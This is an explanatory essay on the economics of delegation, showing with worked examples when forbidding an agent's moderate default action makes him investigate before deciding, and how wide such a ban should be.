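# Restricting an agent's options so that it gathers information before acting

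## How removing an option can make an agent investigate

In economics, delegation means that one party, the principal, leaves a decision to another, the agent, who is better placed to learn the facts. The principal sets the rules and bears the result of the decision. The agent may investigate, and then chooses or proposes an action. Shareholders delegate to a chief executive in this way, as does a dean to a hiring committee and a society to its judges. The principal usually limits the agent to a permitted set of actions, also called the delegation set. For example, a manager may spend up to a ceiling, and a judge in a criminal trial may convict or acquit.

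Limits on an agent's options usually protect the principal from an agent whose aims differ from hers, but they can also encourage him to gather information. Even an agent who wants exactly what the principal wants may decide without investigating, because he alone spends the time and effort while she shares the benefit. Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, showed that a principal can sometimes overcome this by forbidding the moderate option that an uninformed agent would pick. The agent then has to choose between more extreme actions, any of which may turn out badly wrong, so he has more reason to find out which one is right.

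### A three-state example

Szalay introduces the idea with a small example with three possible states of the world, three actions, and two parties who agree completely about which action suits which state. The example is abstract, but one can read it as a board of directors (the principal) asking a manager (the agent) to decide how large a plant to build when nobody yet knows how strong demand will be. Each party receives the full payoff shown in the table.

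| Demand | Probability | Small plant | Medium plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3/8 | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| Moderate | 1/4 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| High | 3/8 | −16 | −4 | 0 |

The payoffs are quadratic losses, so the loss is the square of the error. The three plant sizes are at 0, 2 and 4 on a scale, and so are the three levels of demand. A plant one size off therefore gives a loss of 2² = 4, and a plant two sizes off gives one of 4² = 16.

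A manager who knows demand always builds the right plant and gets 0. A manager who knows only the probabilities does best with the medium plant, which is one size off in two of the three states and gives him 3/8 × (−4) + 3/8 × (−4) = −3 on average. The medium plant is therefore his default action, the permitted action that he takes without investigating. It is a typical middle option because it is the best choice only one time in four but never gives him less than −4.

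Suppose that the manager can learn the state of demand for certain by spending an amount *c*, in the same units as the payoffs. This spending is his effort, the costly work that makes learning the truth more likely, and the board cannot observe it. He is willing to spend up to the value of information, which is his expected payoff when informed minus his expected payoff when uninformed. Here it is 0 − (−3) = 3, so he studies the market if *c* is below 3 and otherwise builds the medium plant without studying it. The board would also gain 3 from the study. If *c* is between 3 and 6, their combined gain exceeds the cost, but the manager does not carry out the study because he would bear the whole cost and get only half of the benefit.

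The board cannot solve the problem by ordering the manager to study the market, because a manager who did no research proposes a medium plant, just like one who studied the market and found moderate demand.

If the board now removes the medium plant from the permitted set, an uninformed manager has to build small or large. Either choice gives him an expected payoff of 1/4 × (−4) + 3/8 × (−16) = −7. An informed manager still builds the best size when demand is low or high. He misses by one size only when demand is moderate, losing 4 with probability 1/4, so his expected payoff falls from 0 to −1. The value of information is now −1 − (−7) = 6, and the manager will give up as much as 6 in payoff to learn demand, compared with 3 before.

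The ban hurts him in both conditions. It hurts him four times as much when he is ignorant, because the ignorant manager relies on the medium plant every time and the informed manager needs it one time in four. The same comparison works for any permitted set *D*. Write *s* for the state, *a* for the action and *u* for the agent's payoff. The value of information is then

V(D) = E[max u(a, s)] − max E[u(a, s)],

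where E stands for the average over states and both maxima run over the actions in *D*. In the left-hand term the agent sees the state and then picks an action; in the right-hand term he picks one action for all states. Deleting an action can never raise either term. It raises the difference when it lowers the uninformed payoff by more than the informed one.

This works only if the agent cares enough about the outcome. If the manager bore only a tenth of each loss in the table, the ban would raise the most he would pay for a market study from 0.3 to 0.6, so he still would not commission one that cost him 1.

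### Who gains from the ban

Whether the board should impose the ban depends on the cost of the study and on whose welfare counts. The next table uses the payoffs above to compare the situations with and without the ban.

| Cost of the study | Manager investigates without the ban | Manager investigates with the ban | Change for the board | Change for the manager | Change for both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
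| Below 3 | Yes | Yes | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 to 4 | No | Yes | +2 | −1 to −2 | +1 to 0 |
| 4 to 6 | No | Yes | +2 | −2 to −4 | 0 to −2 |
| Above 6 | No | No | −4 | −4 | −8 |

A board that ignores the manager's cost gains whenever that cost is between 3 and 6. Its expected payoff rises from −3, when the manager builds a medium plant without a study, to −1. The manager bears the cost of the study as well as his share of the losses, and he is always worse off than before.

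With the ban and a study, the two parties together receive −2 − *c*; without the ban and without a study they receive −6. The ban therefore raises their total only if *c* is below 4. When *c* is between 3 and 4, as Szalay points out, both can come out ahead if the board forbids the middle action and also pays the manager. If *c* is 3.5, for instance, the manager loses 1.5 from the ban and the board gains 2, so a fixed payment of 1.75 leaves each of them better off. Because the payment is the same whatever the manager does, it gets him to accept the ban but doesn't give him a reason to investigate, which comes from the ban itself.

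Between 4 and 6, the board can still get its study done, but no side payment can satisfy both parties because the manager loses more than the board gains. Their combined payoff would be higher if he built the medium plant without the study. A principal who has to attract agents will probably bear this loss by paying higher salaries, though one who can simply assign the task may never notice it.

When the study costs less than 3 or more than 6, the ban only harms the board. Below 3, the manager would have done the study anyway, and the ban keeps the board from getting the right plant in a quarter of cases. Above 6, he still does not do the study and now gambles on a small or a large plant. The board then loses 4, twice the most it could have gained.

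### Why the principal does not simply pay for accuracy

Even when the ban makes the manager investigate, he builds the wrong plant whenever demand is moderate, which adds 2 on average to the pair's combined loss. The board could avoid this by paying him a fixed sum minus its own loss. He would then carry both losses, so the study would be worth 6 to him with all three plants available, and he would investigate exactly when the pair would want him to. Szalay grants that such a payment solves the problem completely if the contract can refer to how the advice turned out, and the agent does not mind risk and has unlimited wealth to cover the bad cases. The ban is therefore a second choice for when the principal cannot pay for accuracy.

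In many settings, paying an agent for results does not work well. In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the agent receives a flat wage either because he is so averse to income risk that pay tied to results does not motivate him, or because no contract can refer to the principal's benefit. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts, adds a practical reason in his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). In his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate, he had to collect data from the factories for a planning model that would guide investment, and the factory managers wanted to know which numbers would get them the money. He concludes that strong financial incentives inside firms often misfire, and that it is sometimes best to do without performance pay. He also cites the bank Wells Fargo, where managers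 sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses. An adviser paid according to some measure of accuracy has a similar temptation to improve his score rather than his advice.

For judges, the obstacle is one of principle. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2010)12 of the Committee of Ministers to member states on judges* (2010) advises governments to avoid systems that make judges' core pay depend on performance, because such systems could endanger their independence. It also advises against penalties that might replace a bonus. Judges should face no civil or disciplinary liability for how they weigh evidence, except in cases of malice or gross negligence, and should not be held personally accountable when a higher court overturns their decision. A state may still discipline a judge who fails to carry out his duties efficiently and properly, but open neglect is easier to discipline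 than a hasty reading of the file. Practice varies between states. Another Council of Europe text, which surveys how member states evaluate their judges, lists "performance based" salaries among the uses of evaluation.

Hiring committees face a more ordinary difficulty in getting feedback on their decisions. A department may need ten years to learn whether it hired well, and it will not learn how the people it rejected would have done there.

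Szalay suggests that some institutions already restrict choices where they cannot use pay as an incentive. A judge who tries a case without a jury must convict or acquit, with no compromise available even if the evidence turns out to be insufficient. Recruiting committees in economics departments can reject a candidate, interview them, or fly them out for a visit. Szalay says that committees in political science have no interview stage, so they must either reject candidates or fly them out. Competition authorities sometimes have to declare whether a merger harms consumers. These examples only illustrate the idea, since Szalay offers no evidence that committees without interviews read applications more carefully, and two-way verdicts have justifications other than making judges diligent.

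The judicial case also shows that the effect of removing an option depends on which options remain. The table for the plant treats errors in both directions as equally bad. Suppose instead that the judge loses 8 by acquitting a guilty defendant but still loses 16 by convicting an innocent one, with the other numbers unchanged. Without a compromise verdict, a judge who has not read the file acquits and expects 1/4 × (−4) + 3/8 × (−8) = −4, while one who has read it expects −1. The value of information is therefore 3, the same as if a compromise were available. Removing the compromise makes verdicts less accurate without giving the judge more reason to read the file, because the expected loss from acquitting by default is too small.

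In intermediate cases, the principal can vary pay with what the agent recommends but not with whether the recommendation proves right. Szalay finds that the principal then doesn't need to ban the middle action and can instead pay the agent less for choosing it. His example is a fund manager who promises to pick investments actively and accepts a large fine if he just tracks the index.

### Removing the extremes and removing the middle

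Economists had studied restrictions on agents for decades before 2005, and they mostly gave the opposite advice. In work dating back to the late 1970s, including *On The Theory of Delegation*, Holmström considered an agent who already has the facts but has a bias, meaning that the agent's preferences differ systematically from the principal's given the same facts. The remedy is to remove the options at the extreme the agent favors too much.

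The simplest case is a manager who likes to run a large business. Suppose the right scale of investment is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the manager knows the right scale but always wants 0.2 more. If the board lets him choose freely, he overshoots by 0.2 every time, and the board's quadratic loss is 0.04. If the board instead sets a ceiling of 0.8, the manager reaches it whenever the right scale is above 0.6. The right scale averages 0.8 over that range, so the ceiling is correct on average there, and the board's expected loss falls to about 0.029. For a constant bias of this kind, and under a regularity condition on the probabilities, later work confirms that the best permitted set is an unbroken interval, as *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

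The calculation takes the manager's knowledge for granted. If he still has to acquire it, trimming the extremes works against the principal. In the three-plant example the effect of each possible restriction is easy to compute:

| Permitted plants | Uninformed payoff | Informed payoff | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Small and large | −7 | −1 | 6 |
| Medium and large | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
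| Medium only | −3 | −3 | 0 |

Forbidding the small plant does not affect the uninformed manager, who would not have built it. The informed manager would have built it in three cases out of eight, so the ban halves the value of information. If only the medium plant is allowed, information has no value. According to Szalay, Holmström observed that more freedom to choose among extreme options gives an agent more reason to acquire information.

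In Aghion and Tirole's model, giving an agent the right to decide strengthens his incentive to investigate. The principal and the agent both look into a set of projects that at first seem alike, and each learns either everything or nothing about them, with a probability that depends on effort. If the principal keeps the right to decide, she overrules the agent whenever she is informed, so his findings matter only when she has none. Let *E* be the probability that she is informed, *b* the agent's benefit from his favourite project, and β the fraction of *b* that he gets, on average, from hers. An increase in his chance of learning the truth is then worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him per unit of probability. If he holds the right to decide, it is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*. With *E* and β both at one half, his incentive rises from half of *b* to three quarters of it. The principal also investigates less once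 she has given the decision away, which strengthens his incentive further. However, she loses control over the choice of project, since an informed agent picks the one he likes best.

A footnote in the same paper comes close to the later idea. Responding to a referee, Aghion and Tirole consider adding a project that the agent knows, without investigating, to be good for him and that is bad for the principal. They reply that giving the agent authority might then reduce his effort, because he could fall back on this project, and that the best contract would rule it out in advance. Such a contract bans a default action to encourage effort, but the banned project is one the principal would never want.

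Szalay added a reason to forbid an action that both parties consider the best choice when the agent has no information. He combined two assumptions that earlier work had kept separate, taking from Holmström a principal who can observe and restrict actions, and from Aghion and Tirole an agent who has to work for his information. He then removed the conflict of interest over the decision itself, so that any gain from a restriction could come only from greater effort. His general model allows a continuous range of actions and effort that only sometimes succeeds, and later models include biased agents. These models refine the result without changing this logic.

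A gap in the middle of a permitted set can also restrain an agent who has nothing left to investigate. He and colleagues study a principal who does not know how often each state occurs and judges a rule by its worst case. Her agent knows the state and always wants a somewhat higher action than she does. The best rule always allows one low default action, forbids the actions just above it, and allows a range of higher ones with limits that vary at random. The gap keeps the agent at the default when he would prefer a slightly higher action, because the next permitted action is too high for him.

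## Checking whether a ban would help at all

As the plant example showed, a ban motivates an agent to gather information only if it hurts him more when he is uninformed than when he is informed. A principal can check this before she removes any options, and many bans don't meet this condition.

Suppose that she is thinking of banning a single option, and that an investigation would reveal the truth. If the option is not the default action, the ban fails at once, like the ban on the small plant, because only an informed agent would miss the option. If the option is the default, the uninformed agent has to fall back on his second-best guess and loses the difference between the two. The informed agent loses only in the states where the default really was best, and there he loses its lead over the best option that remains. The ban therefore raises the value of information if

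E[u(d, s)] − E[u(r, s)] > Σ p(s) × (lead of d in state s),

where *d* is the default, *r* is the second-best guess, *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, and the lead counts as zero wherever another option is at least as good. In the plant example the left side is 4 and the right side is 1.

*Constraining to Motivate* (2021) models an agent who wants to keep his post and reaches much the same condition. A restriction motivates him to gather information exactly when it makes the action he would take without information unsafe for him. If the principal instead forbids the action most valuable to an informed agent, he can still take the safe action and has no need to learn anything.

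### A default that the principal should not ban

A machine has stopped because one of its three parts has failed. The fault is in part A with probability 0.6, and in parts B and C with probability 0.2 each. The owner is the principal and a technician is the agent. The technician replaces one part, and both people get 1 if it was the faulty one and 0 otherwise. Economists call these state-matching payoffs, because each state has one right action and all the others are equally wrong.

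If the technician doesn't inspect the machine, he replaces part A and expects a payoff of 0.6. The owner might hope to make him inspect by banning the replacement of A. Suppose first that he either pays for an inspection that always finds the fault or learns nothing. Before the ban, the inspection is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 to him. After the ban, an uninformed technician replaces B or C and expects 0.2, while an informed one can repair the machine only when the fault is in B or C and expects 0.4. The inspection is now worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the ban has halved his incentive to inspect.

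The same thing happens with any probabilities. Banning the most likely action lowers the informed agent's chance of choosing correctly by the full probability that the banned action is right. It lowers the uninformed agent's chance by only the difference between that probability and the next highest, so the value of information always falls by the probability that the second most likely action is right.

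Many investigations give partial answers. A technician can run a quick check that leaves some doubt, and he can aim it at the part he suspects most. Economists model this as flexible learning, in which the agent chooses what to find out and how precisely, and better evidence has a higher cost. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) makes the cost proportional to the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. One bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss, and the technician's cost rises by the same amount for each bit of uncertainty he expects to remove.

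When the two parties share the same beliefs and have state-matching payoffs, the principal's expected payoff in this model is

(1 + δ) × P / (K + δ).

Here *K* is the number of actions the agent ever takes, and *P* is the total probability of the states those actions match. If learning one bit reduces the agent's payoff by κ, then δ = 2^(1/κ) − 1, so δ grows as κ falls. When κ is 1/3, δ is 7. With all three parts allowed, the technician replaces each some of the time, and the owner gets 8 × 1/10 = 0.8. If she bans part A, she gets 8 × 0.4/9, about 0.36.

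Ilinov and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the principal can never do better than to leave the agent's options unrestricted. The formula shows why. The agent adds an action exactly when the probability of its state is higher than *P*/(*K* + δ) for the actions he already uses, which is also exactly when adding it raises that ratio. So he uses the set of actions that is best for her, even though he bears the cost of learning and she does not. Banning an action he never takes makes no difference, and banning any other action hurts her.

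They agree that banning the most likely action would make the agent learn more, but say that the losses from being unable to take it would outweigh the benefit. In the repair problem, whether the ban increases learning depends on the price of information. When a bit costs 1, the technician would replace part A without checking anything, and the ban raises his learning from zero to about 0.03 bits. When a bit costs one third, the ban reduces his learning from 0.45 bits to 0.20. At both prices, he learns only to tell B from C under the ban, which is no use in the 60 percent of cases where the fault is in A.

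For such problems, Ilinov and colleagues recommend choosing a different agent. The best agent agrees with the principal about which action is most likely to be right but is less sure of it, with beliefs proportional to the square roots of hers. An owner whose beliefs are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 should hire a technician whose beliefs are about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. If information costs one third per bit, this raises her payoff from 0.80 to 0.82. If she can pay or charge the technician depending on which part he replaces, she can get the same result from one who shares her beliefs. Choosing a different agent requires a pool of agents with known opinions, and the gain in this example is small.

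### A default worth banning

Bans fail here because of the payoffs, not because learning is flexible, as a small change to the repair problem shows. Suppose the technician can also patch the machine so that it runs at reduced capacity, which is worth 0.7 to each party whichever part has failed. The patch is never the best repair, but it's better than a guess, so it becomes the default. The table gives the owner's expected payoff under three permitted sets.

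| How the technician learns | Cost | Patch, A, B and C | A, B and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Flexible | 1/3 per bit | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Flexible | 1 per bit | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

If the owner bans the patch, the uninformed payoff drops from 0.7 to 0.6 and the informed payoff stays at 1, so the value of a full inspection rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The ban therefore gets a technician to inspect if his cost of doing so is between 0.3 and 0.4. The theorem in *Optimally Biased Expertise* doesn't apply because the patch is a safe action that matches no state, and Ilinov and colleagues say their setting contains no such action.

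With flexible learning, banning the patch also helps when the price of information is moderate and hurts when it is high, but the ban changes what the technician learns as well as how much. At a price of one third per bit, a technician who is allowed to use the patch checks only whether part A is at fault. If he thinks it is, he replaces it, and otherwise he patches the machine, so he never replaces B or C. Without the patch he has to consider all three parts, and he acquires 0.45 bits instead of 0.12. The owner gains only 0.04 because the patch already protected her when he had not identified the faulty part.

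### Why no removal works for every agent

The ban on the patch works for a technician with particular beliefs and a particular way of learning. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, studies when a change to an agent's options makes information more valuable regardless of such details. He requires that the change not lower the value of any experiment, from a full inspection to a faint hint, under any prior (the agent's beliefs before he learns anything) that gives each state some chance.

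Whitmeyer's answer uses the agent's value function, which gives the agent's highest expected payoff at each possible belief. Evidence spreads out the agent's beliefs, sometimes making him more confident in one state and sometimes in another, so it is worth more to him the more sharply this function curves upward. Whitmeyer proves that a change meets his standard exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex, meaning that the difference never curves downward. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) compares decision problems in the same way. As its title suggests, information becomes more valuable in this sense when the agent faces, in effect, his old problem plus another one.

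Adding an option can make all information at least as valuable as before. Whitmeyer's example is a doctor treating a hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first she can only do nothing or put on a cast. Adding surgery makes no information less valuable, because she would choose it only at beliefs where she would otherwise have used a cast. Whitmeyer calls such an option refining. A cautious program of exercises is not refining, because it replaces doing nothing at some beliefs and the cast at others. If a sprain and a break are equally likely, any evidence helps a doctor who must choose between doing nothing and using a cast. Once she can prescribe exercises, weak evidence has no value to her because she would prescribe them whatever it showed.

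An insurer who stops covering the exercises would give some doctors more reason to examine the hand and others less. A doctor who is fairly sure of a sprain does nothing by default, so the ban does not lower her payoff from deciding without an X-ray. But it removes a treatment she might have chosen after a worrying X-ray, so the X-ray is worth less to her.

The same argument applies to removals in general. The agent's payoff is unchanged at any belief where the best option survives the ban, and it falls at any belief where he needed the banned option. The difference between the new and old value functions is therefore zero over one region and negative elsewhere. A convex function cannot have this shape if the zero region has any breadth. Whitmeyer concludes that, with a finite set of options, removal can meet his standard only in two situations. Either the removed options never gave the agent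 anything that the rest did not, or the ban removes every option that was the single best choice at some belief. In the second case, the agent effectively faces a new problem.

Szalay's result survives this because it is narrower. At the prior in the plant example, the ban raises the value of full information and does not lower the value of any other study, because it lowers an uninformed manager's expected payoff by exactly 4 and would lower it by no more than 4 at any other belief. The result depends on low and high demand being exactly equally likely, so that the manager is indifferent between the small and the large plant once the medium one is banned.

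Whitmeyer also shows that, at a single fixed prior, removing options that matter can raise the value of every experiment only if the agent's default is among them. Even then, at almost all priors, some experiment loses value unless the new default was no better than the old one in any state. The few exceptions are priors, like the one in the plant example, at which the agent is exactly indifferent between two options.

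In the repair problem, banning the patch made the technician pay for a full inspection, but the same ban can make a less informative test worthless to him. Suppose that, instead of a full inspection, he can read a sensor that lights up in half of the cases where part A has failed and never otherwise. If he is allowed to patch the machine, he replaces A when the sensor lights up, which happens with probability 0.3, and otherwise patches. His payoff is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79, so the sensor is worth 0.09 to him. If the owner bans the patch, the sensor is worth nothing to him, because he replaces A whether or not it lights up. A is still the most likely fault when the sensor stays dark.

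Whitmeyer explains the difference from Szalay in a similar way. Szalay's principal knows the agent's prior and how he learns, so she can use both to decide which actions to remove, and she has a continuous range of actions to choose from. In Whitmeyer's general result, an adversary may choose the prior and the cost of learning after seeing which actions were removed. A principal who knows her agent well can reasonably rely on Szalay's result, while one who writes a single rule for many unfamiliar agents is closer to Whitmeyer's case.

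An agent who can choose flexibly what to learn may learn less even when all information becomes more valuable to him. In Whitmeyer's example, which fixes the prior, adding two options raises the value of every experiment, yet an agent with a certain cost function acquires strictly less information. Whitmeyer also finds that with three or more states, only trivial changes to the options guarantee more learning for every prior and every cost function in a broad family. After other changes, the agent may learn something different that can't be ranked as more or less than what he learned before.

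### What a designer has to find out first

To judge whether a ban would help, the principal most needs to know what the agent does when he has not investigated, and what he would do instead if that were banned. A technician who already puts the probability that part A has failed at 0.75 replaces it rather than patching, because he prefers replacement whenever that probability is above 0.7. Banning the patch therefore gives him no new reason to inspect. A principal with several agents should expect the same ban to motivate some of them to investigate and not others. She may learn more from what they do when short of time than from what they report after a proper investigation.

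The principal also needs to know how often the option she wants to ban is the best one. A ban can increase the agent's motivation to gather information and still be a bad idea. Suppose moderate demand in the plant example had a probability of 0.9, and low and high demand had 0.05 each. A ban on the medium plant would still double the value of information, from 0.4 to 0.8, but the board would expect −3.6 from an informed manager under the ban, compared with −0.4 from an uninformed one who could build the medium plant.

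This suggests a second check for a principal and an agent who want the same result. If a fully informed agent would do worse under the ban than an uninformed agent would without it, the principal should keep the option, whatever the learning costs and however learning works. This is because an agent under the ban can't do better than he would with full information, while an agent without it never does worse, before subtracting his learning costs, than he would uninformed. Banning part A fails the check, since a fully informed agent gets 0.4 under the ban and an uninformed agent gets 0.6 without it. Banning the patch passes, with 1 against 0.7, but the table shows that this ban can still lead to a worse result when learning costs are high.

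Finally, she has to know what kind of evidence the agent can get and how much money or effort it takes him to get it. If an investigation settles the question, she can judge the ban from the two expected payoffs and a rough estimate of the money or effort required. If it only gives hints, she should work out the informed payoff from the hints he would get, because a ban that makes the complete answer more valuable may make the hints worthless. When she can't tell which kind of evidence he can get, the case for a ban is strongest if the default is a safe option that is almost never the best one and a wrong guess would leave the agent much worse off.

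## Choosing how much of the middle to remove

The manager in the plant example had only three sizes to choose from, so the board could either keep the medium plant or ban it. Many decisions, such as setting a budget or the length of a prison sentence, lie on a continuous scale. The principal then has to decide how wide a band of actions around the default to forbid, from a narrow one to almost everything except the extremes. Szalay works out how wide the band should be in the general model that follows his three-state example.

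### The general model

The right action, *s*, can lie anywhere in an interval, and both parties know how likely each value is. If the agent takes action *a*, the principal loses ½(*a* − *s*)² and the agent loses α times as much. His stake, α, is how much he cares about a good decision compared with how much she does. They agree on the best action in every state.

The agent's effort *e* is the probability that his investigation succeeds. A success reveals *s* exactly, and a failure reveals nothing. Effort gives him disutility *g*(*e*), and each further percentage point adds more disutility than the one before. The principal sees neither the effort nor whether the investigation succeeded. In the model, she also commits to her restrictions, so she refuses a forbidden action even if the agent admits that he found nothing.

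Szalay first considers an agent who is so averse to income risk that the principal can only pay him a fixed wage. She sets it just high enough for him to accept the job. Any loss that a ban imposes on him therefore raises the wage she has to pay, so she does best by minimizing their combined loss, which is (1 + α) times the expected loss from the decision plus the cost of effort.

Without a ban, an agent whose investigation fails chooses μ, the average of the possible right actions. He expects to lose ασ²/2, where σ² is the variance of *s*, while an agent who succeeds loses nothing. Information is therefore worth ασ²/2 to him, and he works until the marginal cost of effort reaches that amount. Because information is worth (1 + α)σ²/2 to the two parties together, he works less than would be best for them jointly.

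### Why the best ban is a single symmetric gap

An informed agent with free choice already takes the right action, so the principal can encourage him to gather information only by making it worse to stay uninformed. An agent who has learned nothing takes the permitted action closest to μ, and only its distance from μ affects his expected loss. To push him a distance *w* away, she must forbid every action closer to μ than *w* and leave at least one at that distance. Removing more would take useful actions away from an informed agent without changing the uninformed agent's payoff.

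The best permitted set is therefore the whole range except one gap from μ − *w* to μ + *w*. The gap is symmetric around μ even when the probabilities are lopsided, because errors of the same size are equally bad in both directions. If μ lies near one end of the range, the gap never extends past that end, because widening it further would weaken the incentive.

With a different loss function the gap could be lopsided, but it would still be a single interval as long as learning is all-or-nothing. Szalay also considers an agent whose effort gives it a more precise signal instead of a better chance of learning the whole truth. A wider gap still motivates this agent, because with better evidence it wants an action close to μ less often, but the best permitted set is hard to find. Flexible learning also raises the problems that appeared in the repair example.

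Szalay proves that a wider gap always produces more effort. As with the medium plant, an uninformed agent needs a banned action every time, while an informed agent needs one only sometimes. Even when an informed agent needs one, the nearest allowed action is almost always less than *w* away.

The numbers are easy to follow when *s* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The average is 0, and a gap of half-width *w* removes the fraction *w* of the range. An uninformed agent then causes the principal an expected loss of 1/6 + *w*²/2, and an informed one causes a loss of *w*³/6, so the value of information to the agent is

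α(1/6 + w²/2 − w³/6).

| Half-width of the gap | Principal's loss if the investigation fails | Principal's loss if it succeeds | Value of information to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167α |
| 0.1 | 0.172 | 0.0002 | 0.172α |
| 0.25 | 0.198 | 0.003 | 0.195α |
| 0.5 | 0.292 | 0.021 | 0.271α |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.500α |

Forbidding the middle tenth of the range raises the value of information to the agent by only 3 percent, whereas forbidding the middle half raises it by 63 percent. If the agent may choose only −1 or 1, the value of information is three times what it would be without a ban, but the principal then loses as much with an informed agent as she would with an uninformed agent who had free choice.

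### When a small gap is worth having

More effort is not always worth its price. Szalay shows that a small gap reduces the combined loss if

g′(e)/g″(e) > (1 + α)(1 − e),

where *e* is the agent's effort without a ban, *g*′ is the cost of a little more effort and *g*″ is the rate at which that cost rises. The right side is the harm to both parties when the investigation fails and the agent has to move away from μ. The left side is the principal's gain from the extra effort, which is larger if the agent's costs rise slowly and he responds readily. The harm to an informed agent drops out, because he rarely needs an action in a tiny gap and misses by a tiny amount when he does.

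A small gap therefore suits an agent who already succeeds most of the time and can still be pushed to do better. One of Szalay's cost functions makes this concrete. It is

g(e) = k[(1 − e) ln(1 − e) + e],

where *k* sets how expensive learning is. Under this function the last bit of certainty is infinitely expensive, so the agent never succeeds every time. The condition becomes *e* > 1 − exp(−(1 + α)). If the agent cares as much as the principal does (α = 1), a small gap helps only when he would have succeeded more than 86 percent of the time without it.

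### How the best width depends on the agent's stake

Szalay finds that the best width for the gap is zero when α is low, meaning the agent cares little about the decision. The best width grows as α rises, then shrinks back to zero. Even a wide gap does little to make an agent who hardly cares work harder, and an agent who cares a great deal does not need one. Between these extremes, the best width grows at first because a more motivated agent responds more strongly to the ban and fails to get the information less often, so the gap does less harm. Once the gap is wide enough that the agent always gets the information, a narrower gap is enough for a still more motivated agent, so the principal can allow some of the middle options again.

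This result assumes that the agent can reach certainty at a finite cost. It describes the narrowest gap that is better than all slightly narrower and slightly wider ones, which may not be the best gap overall. Suppose that *s* is again uniform between −1 and 1 and that effort *e* costs *e*²/12, a rescaled version of an example in one of Szalay's footnotes. The agent's chance of success is then α(1 + 3*w*² − *w*³), capped at 1. The table shows the best gap overall for several values of α.

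| Agent's stake (α) | Success rate without a gap | Best half-width | Success rate with the best gap | Combined loss without a gap | Combined loss with the best gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| 0.55 | 55% | 0.58 | 100% | 0.141 | 0.134 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.52 | 100% | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.30 | 100% | 0.113 | 0.092 |
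| 0.9 | 90% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.099 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Here the best width for the gap is zero until α reaches roughly 0.52, where it jumps to about 0.62, and it shrinks as α rises further. A small gap helps only when α exceeds 0.62. When α is 0.6, forbidding the middle tenth of the range makes the two parties slightly worse off, while forbidding the middle half reduces their combined loss by nearly 10 percent. A principal who tries a narrow ban and gives up when it doesn't help may therefore miss a wide one that would have worked.

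### How wide the gap is in Szalay's own example

Szalay calculates the best gap for the cost function whose last step is infinitely costly, setting α = 1 and *k* = 1/16. When all states are equally likely, the best gap removes about 4.5 percent of the range. It raises the agent's success rate only from 93.1 to 93.2 percent and reduces the combined loss by about 0.02 percent. Changing *k* does not help much, since the best gap under this cost function never exceeds about 5 percent of the range when states are equally likely and α = 1.

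The best gap is wider when middle states are rare. If the two ends together have 99 percent of the probability and the rest is spread evenly over the states in between, the best gap is about 17 percent of the range. This is mainly because banning the middle does little harm when it is almost never the right choice. The gap can add little to the agent's success rate, which would be above 99.9 percent without it. Szalay also shows that the principal should forbid everything except the two extremes if the states in between are rare enough. With his numbers, their combined probability has to be below about two in a million.

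These gaps are much narrower than the ones in the table above because the agent's cost of effort behaves differently. In the table, a modest push makes him certain of success, so he is no longer left uninformed, which is when the ban hurts him most. In the plant example, too, a single payment revealed the whole truth, so the ban could turn a manager who would not look at all into one who always did. In Szalay's example, some failures always remain, and further effort becomes steeply harder as the agent approaches certainty. A principal choosing a width should therefore try to learn whether her agent can settle the question with one more step, such as ordering a test, or is already close to the limit of what he can find out.

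Szalay also considers an agent who would take the job even at the lowest possible wage, so the principal does not have to pay him more to make up for his losses. The best gap is then wider, though its width still grows and then shrinks as α rises. In the example with equally likely states, the principal would forbid about 19 percent of the range instead of 4.5 percent. Her expected loss falls by 6 percent, but the combined loss, which includes the agent's effort, rises by about 2 percent.

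### Fining the middle option instead of banning it

If the agent responds to money, paying him less for the middle action can replace the ban, even when his pay cannot depend on how his advice turned out. Szalay derives the best such contract for an agent who does not mind income risk.

Pay that depends only on the recommendation cannot get both full effort and the right action in every state. For an informed agent to take the right action every time, his pay must be the same for every finding, or he would shift his recommendation towards the better-paid ones. To get full effort, the principal would also have to pay less to an agent who says he found nothing. But that agent could claim he found the middle action to be exactly right, take the same action he would have taken anyway, and collect the full wage.

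The best contract prevents this by having an informed agent take a somewhat more extreme action than the facts call for, except at the two ends of the range. An agent who learned nothing takes μ and receives the lowest pay, and pay rises with the distance from μ. The agent never takes actions very close to μ, other than μ itself. If the contract allowed them at higher pay, an agent who knew nothing could avoid the lowest pay by choosing an action slightly away from μ.

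Consider states that are equally likely between −1 and 1. One contract of this kind moves every informed action 31 percent of the way from the right one to the nearer end, so an agent who learns that the right action is 0.4 takes 0.59. This gives him the same value of information as a ban with half-width 0.5, but the decisions are better:

| | Free choice | Ban with half-width 0.5 | Fine on the middle |
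|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information to the agent | 0.167α | 0.271α | 0.271α |
| Principal's loss from the decision if the investigation fails | 0.167 | 0.292 | 0.167 |
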